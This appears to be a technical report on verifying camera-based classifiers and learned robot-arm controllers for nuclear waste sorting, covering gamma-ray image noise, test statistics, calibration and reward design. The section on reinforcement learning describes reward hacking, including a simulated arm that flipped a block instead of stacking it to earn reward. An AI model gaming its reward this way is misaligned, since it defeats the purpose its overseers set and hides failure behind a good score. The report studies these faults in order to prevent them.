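Khanam and colleagues measured how real gamma rays affect software that finds corners in an image. Robots use these corners to work out how far they have moved. The team photographed a chessboard before and during exposure to cobalt-60, at dose rates from 44 to 175 Gy/h, and counted the corners the software could match between the two pictures. Matches fell by 97.4% to 99.6%, largely because the software mistook specks for corners. An earlier study had found that when matches fell by 92.4%, robots could no longer recognise places they had visited, so Khanam and colleagues judged the images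 unusable for navigation.

They considered the same images good enough for surveillance, because a person can still make out a chessboard behind white dots. They based this on image-quality scores and did not have operators perform a task. One score, for structural similarity, fell to 0.19, just below the 0.2 at which an earlier study had still found images useful. A video camera might do better at the same dose rate, because these images were taken with long exposures.

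The corner-finding program followed hand-written rules. For learned detectors, the closest evidence comes from tests that added artificial noise to non-nuclear images. *AgriPest-YOLO* tested two neural networks that find insects in photographs from light traps. The researchers turned between 0.5% and 5% of pixels white or black, a range that includes the 1.0% to 2.5% in the simple model of gamma specks. Both networks became less accurate as the noise increased, and small insects were especially hard to detect. The modified network remained more accurate than the standard one, by a wider margin with noise than without, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

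*The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods* also found that more noise generally meant fewer detections and lower confidence in household scenes. There were exceptions, such as a picture in which the network missed a clock in the original image but found it in a darkened version. A person therefore cannot reliably judge by eye which images the network will fail on.

These experiments do not give an error rate for a nuclear robot, because real gamma specks are several pixels wide rather than single white pixels, and a screw in a heap is harder to separate than an insect on a plain background. None of the studies described here ran a learned detector on images with real gamma noise, measured how its accuracy fell as nuclear waste items became more hidden, or tested radiation and clutter together during an actual decommissioning task.

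Radiation and clutter together could degrade an image more than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a small screw covers 100 pixels and a cable hides 80 of them. That leaves the network 20 pixels, and a single speck three pixels wide could cover nearly half of those.

### Protecting the camera

Lead reduces gamma radiation by a constant factor for each layer. If one layer halves the dose rate, n layers reduce it to

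R = R₀/2ⁿ

About 12 millimetres of lead halves the gamma radiation from cobalt-60, so a tenfold reduction takes about 40 millimetres. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* points out that such shielding makes robots heavy and bulky, which may stop them fitting through a small opening. A fixed camera in a sorting cell can carry more lead than one on a robot arm.

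A camera behind a thick shield still needs a clear view, which a mirror can provide by reflecting light round a corner. Most of the gamma rays pass straight through the mirror and miss the camera, but some scatter and still reach it, and a dirty or displaced mirror adds its own errors. Moving the camera away from the source also lowers the dose rate, which fell from 501 Gy/h at 0.80 metres to 104 Gy/h at 1.51 metres in tests by Komatsu and colleagues. However, a screw at twice the distance covers only a quarter as many pixels unless the camera has a longer lens.

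Hardened electronics can withstand far higher doses. Khanam and colleagues cite design work on camera chips for doses of several million grays, but tested only ordinary cameras. Hardening mainly extends the life of the electronics, and a hardened sensor that responds to light will still record some gamma specks.

Lidar is further behind in radiation tolerance. Jonasson and colleagues, who work at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, report that nobody has yet produced a portable lidar for high gamma doses. They expect the parts in their prototype to survive about 1 million grays, but they have not yet tested it under radiation. ITER, the international fusion project, has a viewing probe that tolerates 4.8 million grays because its lasers and sensitive electronics stay outside the radiation area. This design suits a fixed installation better than a moving arm, which would have to trail a bulky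 cable.

A more radiation-tolerant camera may not extend the robot's working life by much if another part fails first. *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling* reports that a KUKA robot arm failed at about 165 Gy. The failed part was an optical encoder, which measures the angle of a joint.

### Cleaning up the image

Gamma specks land in different places in each frame, so software can remove many of them by comparing frames. One method takes three frames and keeps the middle value of each pixel. If a speck whitens a pixel with probability p, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three frames have a speck there, which happens with probability

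3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.025, the share of white pixels falls from 2.5% to about 0.18%. With five frames, it falls to about 0.015%.

This works well on a still scene. But five frames at 12 a second span a third of a second, and an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 33 millimetres in that time, more than the 30-millimetre stopping zone in the glovebox example. Comparing frames also doesn't remove hot pixels, because they appear in the same place in every frame. Engineers can map hot pixels with the lens covered and fill them in from neighbouring pixels, but they need to update the map as the damage grows.

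Denoising a single frame is faster but can erase real objects. A common filter replaces each pixel with the median of the three-by-three square around it. A speck one pixel wide disappears because it fills fewer than the five pixels needed to set the median. A shiny wire one pixel wide fills only three, so the filter removes it too, and the operator doesn't see that the tray contains a sharp wire that could pierce a glove.

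A neural network can learn subtler differences between specks and objects, but its training may encourage the same mistake. If training measures the average error over all pixels, erasing a nine-pixel object from a 65,536-pixel image hardly changes the average. A network can also add things that do not exist. *Developing and Evaluating Deep Neural Network-based Denoising for Nanoparticle TEM Images* (2021) found that some networks produced false bright spots resembling columns of atoms in empty parts of electron-microscope images.

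A cleaner-looking picture is weak evidence that the denoiser helps. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) used a more relevant test, which measured whether an observer program could detect a known faint signal in simulated medical images before and after denoising. For a sorting robot, the equivalent would be to place small sharp objects on the tray and count how many the detector finds with the denoiser on and off. The original frames should also stay available so that a person can check whether the denoiser has removed something.

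Developers can instead leave the specks in and train the detector on noisy images. Komatsu and colleagues wrote a simulator partly for this purpose. It calculates how much energy gamma rays leave in each pixel, then adjusts the result to resemble noise from a real camera. Once set up, it can add noise to an image in less than two milliseconds. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, its images scored 0.78 at 104 Gy/h and 0.32 at 501 Gy/h, compared with 0.67 and 0.28 for the model that whitens random pixels. Even two real frames would not score 1, because the specks fall in different places in each frame. The simulator covers only greyscale images and needs real noise from the camera it simulates. Komatsu and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on its output performs better.

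Software can also use the noise as a warning. *Strong Radiation Field Online Detection and Monitoring System with Camera* describes two camera modules, one that measures the dose rate from the specks in its images and one that films the scene. If the dose rate exceeds the range in which engineers tested the detector, the robot could slow down or hand control to a person.

### More than one view

Extra cameras can reveal an object hidden behind another, which denoising cannot do. If each camera independently had a 30% chance of missing a partly hidden item, three cameras would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³). In a real heap the chances are not independent, because an item at the bottom may be invisible from every position and a scratched window may spoil several views at once.

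A person can help when objects are unfamiliar or touch each other. In *Object segmentation in depth maps with one user click* (2018), an operator clicks on an item and a neural network outlines it in a depth image, without having to identify it. The operator can separate two cans that the software might have merged, but cannot click on an item hidden from every camera. To find what is underneath, the robot has to lift the top item and take another picture, so it disturbs the heap before anyone has identified everything in it.

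## How can an image classifier for radioactive waste be verified?

One proposal in ONR's second sandbox would use a learned component to help sort waste by visually identifying particular items, which operators now do by eye. A gamma detector with no learned component would then check the items it picked out. In its April 2026 report, ONR puts the software's current detection performance at about 80%. The manual process combines careful inspection with gamma checks and achieves zero misconsignments. The aim is to maintain that record while finding the items faster.

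ONR does not define the 80%. It could be recall, the share of target items that the software finds, in which case it misses one in five. It could be precision, the share of flagged items that are targets, which would leave the number of missed items unknown. It could also be overall accuracy, which is misleading when one class is rare. If 2% of the items are ILW, software that labels everything as LLW is 98% accurate but finds no ILW. ONR also does not specify which items the software looks for, what test images the developers used, or how many items the manual process's figure of zero is based on.

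### What the gamma detector can catch

Suppose a batch contains 200 ILW items and the camera system misses 20% of them, or 40. If only flagged items go to the gamma detector, it never measures those 40, and they end up in LLW containers however good the detector is. ONR's outline seems to describe this arrangement, since the detector verifies the items that the software has identified.

The result is very different if the detector measures every item and either a camera flag or a high reading is enough to keep an item out of the LLW route. If the detector independently misses 1% of ILW items, the expected number that go astray is

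200 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.4

This estimate assumes that the camera and the detector miss items independently, but a steel plate lying on top of a contaminated valve hides it from the camera and also absorbs some of its gamma rays. If shared causes like this make the detector miss 10% of the items that the camera missed, the expected number of items missed by both rises to 4.

Engineers could overlook this problem if they test the two devices separately. If the detector misses 10% of the camera's 40 misses and 1% of the other 160 ILW items, it misses 5.6 items out of 200, or 2.8%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 200 × 0.20 × 0.028, or about 1.1 items missed by both devices, when the true figure is 4. Engineers need to run both devices on the same items and count the ones that both miss.

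The result also depends on how the system resolves disagreements between the camera and the gamma detector. If a low gamma reading can override a camera flag, all 5.6 of the items the detector misses are missorted and the camera adds no protection.

### Requirements for each kind of mistake

No learned component can meet a requirement to "find every ILW item". Adelard advises specifying the range of inputs and the acceptable performance over that range, which may differ by type of error. Missing an ILW item is usually worse than sending an LLW item for an unnecessary check, so the two errors need separate limits.

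The limit on misses can come from the number of misconsignments that the site could tolerate. If a batch contains N items of a dangerous class, the backup fails to catch a share d of those the camera misses, and the site will accept an average of F errors per batch, the camera's miss rate can be at most

m = F / (N × d)

The figures below are invented, with F set at 0.1, or one error in ten batches.

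| Item | Number per batch | Share of camera misses that the backup also misses | Highest acceptable camera miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILW, with an independent detector | 200 | 1% | 5% |
| ILW, with shared causes of failure | 200 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Aerosol can, with no other check | 50 | 100% | 0.2% |

The aerosol can has the strictest limit because a gamma detector cannot recognise it. A site might make this limit stricter, since a can may burst when a robot cuts it. Software that misses 20% of items would meet none of these limits.

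The other proposals in the sandbox had very different targets. For software that finds defects in X-ray images of welds, the target was a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95% confidence. This is the industry standard. For software that judges how runny a radioactive sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip, the preliminary target was to characterise at least two out of three drops correctly. Neither target would be a sensible default for sorting waste, because the consequences of an error and the backup are different.

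### Choosing the decision threshold

Engineers choose the threshold score above which the system flags an item. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false alarms. An invented classifier might behave like this on the batch of 10,000:

| Threshold | ILW items missed, out of 200 | LLW items flagged, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3,000 |

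Moving from the highest threshold to the lowest prevents 38 misses but adds 2,900 checks. This may be worthwhile if a check takes ten seconds, but not if an operator has to put on an air-fed suit each time. ONR notes that both kinds of error create work, through repeated checks or extra supervision.

If the score is a reliable probability p that the item is ILW, and a miss costs M while a false alarm costs A, flagging the item is the cheaper choice whenever

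p > A / (A + M)

When a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an item is 0.01. It is difficult to quantify the harm from a misconsignment and to know whether the score can be trusted as a probability.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, avoid quantifying the harm of either error. Their example is software that estimates the age of shop customers, where missing a child is a legal matter and stopping an adult is merely inconvenient. They set the threshold so that the software catches every under-18 in the test set, then measure how many adults it also flags. With 60, 600 and 1,500 simulated under-18s, it flagged 18%, 29% and 23% of the adults. The rate was highest with 600 because one under-18 had an unusually high age estimate.

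For waste, this method would show how many false alarms a site must accept to catch every ILW item in the test. A false-alarm rate of 25% would mean checking 2,450 LLW items in each batch. One mislabelled or very unusual item could set the threshold, so the team would need to examine that item closely before accepting the result.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can make the software look more reliable than it is. A nuclear team could choose the threshold using one set of items, then test the software on another set without changing the threshold.

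### Labels from measurement

A test of the classifier is only as reliable as the labels on its images. A photograph does not show whether a valve is intermediate-level waste, so someone has to measure the valve's radioactivity, preferably away from other waste and from several sides, and link the result to its images.

Britain limits LLW to 4 gigabecquerels of alpha activity and 12 of beta and gamma activity per tonne. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) A one-kilogram valve assessed on its own would reach the beta and gamma limit at 12 million becquerels. If its measured activity is 11 million becquerels, with an uncertainty of 20%, it could be either LLW or ILW. The test team could label it as ILW to be cautious or put it in a separate borderline group, but should decide which before running the classifier.

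Radiation measurements can also be unreliable. Brezinski (2026) lists several problems with gamma measurements of waste drums: dense material absorbs some of its own gamma rays, radioactive lumps may lie unevenly in the drum, and a correction that uses an external gamma source may miss those lumps. A label based on the whole drum could therefore be wrong, and it would not show which item inside was responsible for the reading. Alpha particles barely penetrate a layer of dirt, and the equipment supplier Veolia Nuclear Solutions (2025) notes that the difficulties of detecting alpha-contaminated waste differ from those for beta and gamma waste.

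Cameras that form an image from gamma rays may help to find the source. *A computer-vision aided Compton-imaging system for radioactive waste characterization* (Babiano-Suárez, Balibrea-Correa and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable prototype that combines an ordinary image of a drum with an estimate of where the gamma rays come from. The team tried it on real drums at El Cabril, Spain's radioactive waste disposal site. It could help technicians decide which part of a drum to examine, though measuring an item on its own would give a clearer label.

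The sludge project's developers expect to avoid much of the labelling problem by dropping materials with known properties in a test rig. A waste-sorting team could similarly make test pieces containing a known quantity of radioactive material. These pieces would have reliable labels but might look cleaner and more uniform than real waste.

Label errors also limit what a test can show. If 1% of the labels in a set of 3,000 ILW items are wrong, 30 of the items are not ILW. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% would miss about three of the other 2,970, and those three could easily go unnoticed among the 30 labelling errors.

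### Keeping test items out of training

Developers often split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. This is risky when many images show the same object. A camera that films a bolt for ten seconds at 12 frames a second produces 120 nearly identical pictures. A random split puts some in each set, so the classifier can score well by recognising that bolt.

The team should therefore divide the images by item, so that all pictures of a given bolt go into either the training set or the test set. Dividing them by building or waste vault is stricter. If the training images come from three vaults and the test images from a fourth, the test gives some idea of how the classifier handles a new source of waste.

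A classifier can also learn to rely on the background of an image. Adelard describes how software for finding anomalies in medical X-rays might learn to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive examples. In a sorting cell, a classifier might learn to recognise a yellow tray that technicians used only for ILW. It would do well in any test that used the same trays and fail when the site changed them. Photographing both classes on the same trays prevents this shortcut, and swapping the trays during the test would reveal it.

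Adelard points out that even a careful split does not expose faults common to both sets, such as a type of waste missing from the whole collection. A good result on the test set shows only that the model fits this collection, so the team still has to show that the collection resembles the waste the robot will handle.

A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers try 50 versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best test score, they have partly fitted the classifier to the test items. An independent team could keep a test set hidden from the developers and use it once, after the developers have finalised the model and threshold.

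### Rare items and synthetic images

Some of the most important items are rare. If one in every 10,000 items of waste is a lithium battery, a team would have to sort about three million items to find 300. It could instead buy 300 batteries, damage and dirty them realistically, and place them among ordinary waste.

Training data is also scarce. Florida International University built a neural-network detector for nuclear waste and reported that it was extremely accurate, but found that each new class of object required many carefully labelled images. Its researchers are now looking for methods that need less data.

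Adelard describes a trade-off in how often rare items should appear in the data. If the data match normal operation, the overall results are a fair guide to performance, but there may be too few dangerous items to train or test the classifier. Adding more of them solves this but distorts the overall results. For testing, the team can report results for each class separately, then weight them by how common each class is in real waste.

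Synthetic images make it easy to vary an item's position, lighting and damage. ONR suggests considering them, or data from other applications, where real examples are scarce. But a computer model may render rust too evenly or leave out reflections from a scratched window. Adelard thinks it would be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, and sees simulation mainly as a way to fill gaps in other data.

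A team can check the synthetic images by recreating a few hundred real photographs synthetically and running the classifier on both versions. If it misses 2% of items in the synthetic images and 9% in the real ones, the synthetic images are too easy. Similar miss rates suggest that the synthetic images are a fair test, especially if the classifier misses the same items in both versions, but only for the conditions that the photographs covered.

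The weld project shows another way a test set can be incomplete. Its developers train and test the models on images of each type of defect but none of sound welds, so the test can measure how well the software tells one defect from another, but not how often it raises a false alarm on a sound weld. A test of a waste classifier likewise needs many images of ordinary LLW.

### A grid of test conditions

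An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness under particular conditions. Suppose a classifier misses 100 items in 10,000 trials, or 1%. If 90 of those misses occur in the 500 trials with dim light and partly hidden items, the miss rate in those conditions is 18%.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this by dividing the operating envelope into situations and keeping a separate record for each. They applied the method to software that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and report that it revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had masked. Their measure of uncertainty for a situation with n recorded results is typically

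u = 2 / (n + 2)

so u is 1 when there are no results, 0.1 after 18 and less than 0.01 after 299. An untested situation shows up as unknown instead of taking on the average of the others.

For a waste classifier, the grid might have three levels of gamma dose rate, four degrees of occlusion (how much of the item is hidden) and three levels of lighting. This makes 36 combinations:

| Condition | Possible test levels |
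|---|---|
| Dose rate at the camera | Background, typical for the cell, highest permitted |
| Share of the item hidden | None, 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Lighting | Normal, one lamp failed, strong glare |

The levels for occlusion would make vague claims precise. *AI Powered Waste Intelligence* (Prendergast, 2025) describes a commercial sorting system that identifies and locates waste objects "even if partially occluded". A buyer would need to know whether a tenth of the object can be hidden or nine-tenths, and which part. A valve may be easier to recognise when its handle is showing than when only a length of pipe is.

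The team can vary occlusion and lighting with harmless objects in a replica cell. Exposing every combination to a strong gamma source would be slow and wear out cameras, so the team might add recorded gamma noise to most of the images and run fewer trials with real radiation. The tests should include combinations of bad conditions, because a few specks of noise matter more when most of the item is already hidden.

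### How many trials are enough?

A common approach is to require a fixed number of trials without a single miss. If a classifier misses each ILW item with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability that it finds all n items is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the team makes n large enough that a classifier with that miss rate would have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

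(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The result is rounded up to a whole number of trials.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Only items of intermediate-level waste (ILW) can test a claim about how often the classifier misses ILW. If 2% of the waste is ILW, about 15,000 items must be sorted to find 299 ILW items, and about 150,000 to find 2,995.

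*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence usually means that software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

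The same calculation applies to the manual process's record of zero misconsignments. If the operators had handled 299 ILW items without an error, that would support only the claim that their miss rate is below 1%. The record may also be incomplete, since some misconsignments could have gone unnoticed if nobody measured the LLW containers again afterwards.

Zero-failure tests can reject good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a 74% chance of passing 299 trials without a miss. If the team ran 299 trials in each of the 36 grid combinations, 10,764 in all, the classifier would have almost no chance of passing every one. A team can decide before testing to allow a miss and run more trials. For example, 473 trials with no more than one miss also support a miss-rate limit of 1%. Deciding to allow a miss after it has happened does not give the same confidence.

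Retesting creates a similar problem. If developers run a fresh 299-trial test on each of ten successive versions, all with a 1% miss rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The safety case should therefore include the failed attempts.

Sometimes a team wants to estimate the miss rate instead of showing that it is below a limit. For a low miss rate p, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the approximate number of trials needed to estimate it to within d either way:

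n ≥ (z/d)² × p

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes 1,537 trials. The paper acknowledges that collecting this much labelled data is very time-consuming and recommends generating some tests by simulation.

### When trials are dependent or unlike operation

The 299-trial calculation assumes that one miss makes another no more or less likely. Photographing the same rusty valve 299 times would meet the required number of trials but show little about other valves. Misses can also cluster because a lamp fails or a run of similar items comes out of the same vault.

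Salako and Zhao use a model in which x is the overall failure rate and λ is the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the trials are independent, and a classifier with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials. If λ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 22%. If λ is 0.9, it is about 73%, so a classifier that is too unreliable in this way would usually pass. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly 3,000 trials.

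Nobody knows λ exactly, so Salako and Zhao let assessors include their doubts about whether test results are independent, then find the lowest confidence consistent with those doubts. They illustrate the method with a nuclear power plant's protection system and conclude that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic. A waste-sorting team can reduce the dependence between tests by using different items from different vaults, filmed on different days, and counting each item once however many pictures it has.

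Even independent trials can be misleading if they differ from the real work. Mirion, a radiation-measurement company, describes a waste-sorting project for the US Department of Energy in which a robot arm identified and picked up stand-in objects, including soda cans and a green ball, in a mock environment. Such trials are a reasonable way to develop a system, but even a thousand successes with these objects would not establish the miss rate for real waste such as corroded valves.

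If the test includes the right conditions in the wrong proportions, the team can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends weighting the results for each class by how often that class should occur in operation. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of items in clear images and 20% in dim ones. If 10% of the test images are dim, the average miss rate is 3.8%. If 40% of images in the real cell are dim, the expected rate is

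0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

Weighting cannot supply a result for a condition the team never tested. It also depends on a good forecast of the waste, which is hard to make for a vault with poor records.

A more direct method is to run the classifier in shadow mode, in which it labels real waste while operators sort the waste as usual, without using its labels. Engineers would compare the results later. Technicians must measure the gamma radiation from every item or from a random sample. If they measure only the items that the classifier flags, they won't record its misses, and it may appear to miss nothing.

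### Confidence calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the items it gives an 80% probability of being ILW should be ILW. To check this, a team groups the test items by score and compares the average score in each group with the share it classified correctly. If the average score is 90% and 75% were classified correctly, the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points for that group.

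Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many image classifiers were overconfident, and that a simple correction often helped. The correction divides every score by the same number, T, before converting the scores into shares. With T = 2, the share for "pipe" in the earlier example of a pipe, a cable and a glove falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the correction does not fix wrong labels.

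A classifier calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated on another. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration generally worsened as test images became less like the training images. A classifier calibrated in a bright replica could therefore be overconfident in a dim cell, where it also makes more mistakes. A classifier can also be well calibrated across all items but poorly calibrated on a rare class, since 50 aerosol cans hardly affect the average over 10,000 items.

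Adelard advised in 2026 against relying on these confidence values during operation, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the probability of being right. A calibration test provides some of that evidence, but only for the conditions tested. A site could reasonably use the values to decide which items a person should check first, but it would need much stronger evidence to skip an item's gamma measurement because its confidence value was 99.9%.

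### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A classifier gives even an unfamiliar object one of its known labels, so developers can add a test for unfamiliar objects. The simplest test sends an item for checking when the classifier's highest label score is low. Other tests measure how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images, or use a second model trained to estimate how probable the image is.

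These methods can fail by rating an unfamiliar object as more ordinary than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on.

False alarms are another difficulty. If 20 of 10,000 items are unfamiliar, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 18 useful alerts and 499 false ones. Operators may stop taking the alerts seriously.

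To measure the detection rate for unfamiliar objects, the team needs test objects that the developers left out of training, preferably chosen by other people. The result will still depend on that choice, because a toy in a pile of pipes is much easier to notice than an unfamiliar type of valve. This method also cannot replace the radiation measurement, because an intermediate-level waste bolt that looks identical to a low-level waste bolt will not appear unfamiliar to a camera.

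### What a robustness proof covers

Unlike testing, which checks individual images, a formal robustness proof covers every image within a set distance of a given one. For example, it might show that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% cannot alter the label.

For a very simple classifier the calculation is short. Let m be the lead of "pipe" over "cable", and let wᵢ be the effect of pixel i on that lead. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the lead can shrink by no more than

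ε × Σᵢ|wᵢ|

If m is larger than this, "pipe" still ranks above "cable" under any combination of the changes. In a neural network, software has to calculate such limits layer by layer. The limits usually become looser along the way, so the calculation may fail to prove that a label is stable even when it is.

Another method classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. Its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and could guarantee the right label for 49% of test images under any change of size up to 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial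 Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the figure to 71% by reducing the noise in the copies before classifying them.

This is real progress, but 0.5 is small compared with the image changes that can occur in a nuclear cell. In a greyscale image, a gamma speck that turns one black pixel white is a change of size 1, twice the limit. A cable that covers 80 pixels of a screw and changes the brightness of each by 0.3 makes a change of size about 2.7. Proofs are more useful for slight sensor noise or a small shift in brightness, where they could replace many near-identical tests.

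A proof of stability does not show that the label is right. If a glove completely covers a battery, the camera records only the glove. The proof may then guarantee that every slightly different image also gets the label "glove", even though there is a battery underneath.

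## How can a learned movement controller be verified?

Engineers cannot test a movement controller on a fixed collection of pictures, as they can an image classifier, because each movement affects the next camera image. If the controller moves a gripper 5 millimetres too far to the left, the next image comes from that position, and the next movement starts there. A retrained controller takes the arm through different positions, so recordings of the old controller's trials are little use for judging the new one, and the team has to run the whole task again.

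### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the controller performs each one correctly 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. To complete 99% of tasks, the controller could make only one error in about 5,000 steps.

Real steps are rarely independent. An arm that stops short of a can may close the gap after the next image, but other errors build up. If each of the 50 steps misses by 1 millimetre, forwards or backwards at random, the total error is typically about 7 millimetres (√50). If a badly calibrated camera makes every step miss in the same direction, the total is 50 millimetres, enough to carry the arm through the 30-millimetre stopping zone in the glovebox example. A test of single steps would give the same average error size in both cases.

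### Faults learned from a reward

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may fail to avoid a hazard that the designers left out of the reward, or even one that they included. Suppose the arm earns 10 points for placing an object, loses 1 for each second and loses 5 for brushing a glove. The direct route takes 4 seconds and brushes the glove, so it scores 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. The route around the glove takes 10 seconds and scores 0, so training will favour the route that brushes the glove.

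Designers can instead set a separate limit on the expected number of glove contacts and train the controller to maximize its reward within that limit. They then don't have to weigh contacts against time in the reward, but a limit on the average still permits some contacts.

A controller can also earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to turn the block upside down instead of stacking it.

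A sign error in the reward can train a controller to do what it should avoid. The delivery-vehicle example in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* subtracts a penalty from the reward, but the printed formula sets the collision penalty at −10, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for crashing. This is probably a misprint, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8% of tests. The paper recommends judging a controller by measures other than its reward, which would expose such a mistake in a real training program.

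### Faults learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the arm, while a computer records the images and commands. A training program then adjusts a network until it gives similar commands for similar images. This method avoids the random early movements of reinforcement learning and needs no reward formula. Burn, Short and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, note that imitation learning uses data efficiently but may perform worse on unfamiliar versions of a task or with kinds of contact missing from the training data.

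Skilled operators keep the gripper close to a good path, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a bad position. Once the learned controller strays from that path, it may reach states that no demonstrator visited. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is bad too. If it makes its first error with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

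B ≈ εT²/2

as long as errors are rare. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can grow with the square of the task's length in this way. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the exact figure is about 11 bad steps, compared with half a step if the controller always recovered at once.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation. The learned controller performs the task, an expert supplies the right command for each state it reaches, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the controller. For a glovebox arm, a team could do this in a replica glovebox, starting with the gripper tilted or a can half out of its grip.

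Demonstrators may also use information that the recordings lack. In the Oldbury trials, the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes. A network trained only on camera data would have to infer that resistance from the images.

### The University of York's glovebox arm

The most relevant British study is the University of York's AID project (Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning), funded by RAICo. The team built a mock glovebox to investigate how to assure a robot arm controlled by reinforcement learning. They used a UR16e industrial arm, a two-finger OnRobot RG2 gripper and a 3D camera on each side of the workspace (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025, *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*). They also 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets, made a "glass wall" that could cause visual problems, and reproduced the setup in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, to train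 the controller.

The task was to identify different types of object, pick them up and move them, according to the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025). The team examined how each function of the arm could fail and how severe the effects would be, then used SHARD to look for hazards from the learned controller. Neither account lists the individual hazards, but the resulting safety requirements indicate what concerned the team:

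- the arm must classify objects correctly and put them in the right place;
- it must handle them safely;
- it must complete its tasks reliably;
- it must preserve the glovebox's integrity and the arrangement of its contents.

In this analysis, Imrie and Stefanakos assume that objects are already disentangled, that the robot gets no manual correction or help from sensors outside the system, and that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety. The first assumption makes the problem easier than it would be in an old glovebox full of cable and scrap. The other two make it harder, because a real design could include a separate force limiter.

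The team also had to adapt AMLAS, York's method for assuring learned components. In supervised learning, a team can specify the correct label for each image, but in reinforcement learning a single movement often cannot be judged safe or unsafe by itself, so the requirements have to cover sequences of movements. The training data come from the simulator, so the team needs evidence that the simulator's physics is accurate and that its glovebox resembles the real one.

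York described testing in simulation and on the real arm as part of the project. Neither account gives the number of trials, the success rate or the collision rate for either type of test. The project therefore offers a way to organise the evidence, but doesn't provide a measurement of a glovebox arm's reliability.

### Numbers from a simpler robot

The York researchers did publish figures for the simulated delivery vehicle in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. It had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. After the developers' own 1,000 trials appeared to satisfy all three requirements, a verification team ran tests that the developers had not seen:

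| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | No more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The difficult starts revealed a weakness that the random starts had not, and the paper advises returning to the training and test plans. The score of 60.8% in 500 trials with random starts is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 65%, so it does not establish that the rate is at least 60%. The requirement also limited the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test result was an average, which could include some much longer visits.

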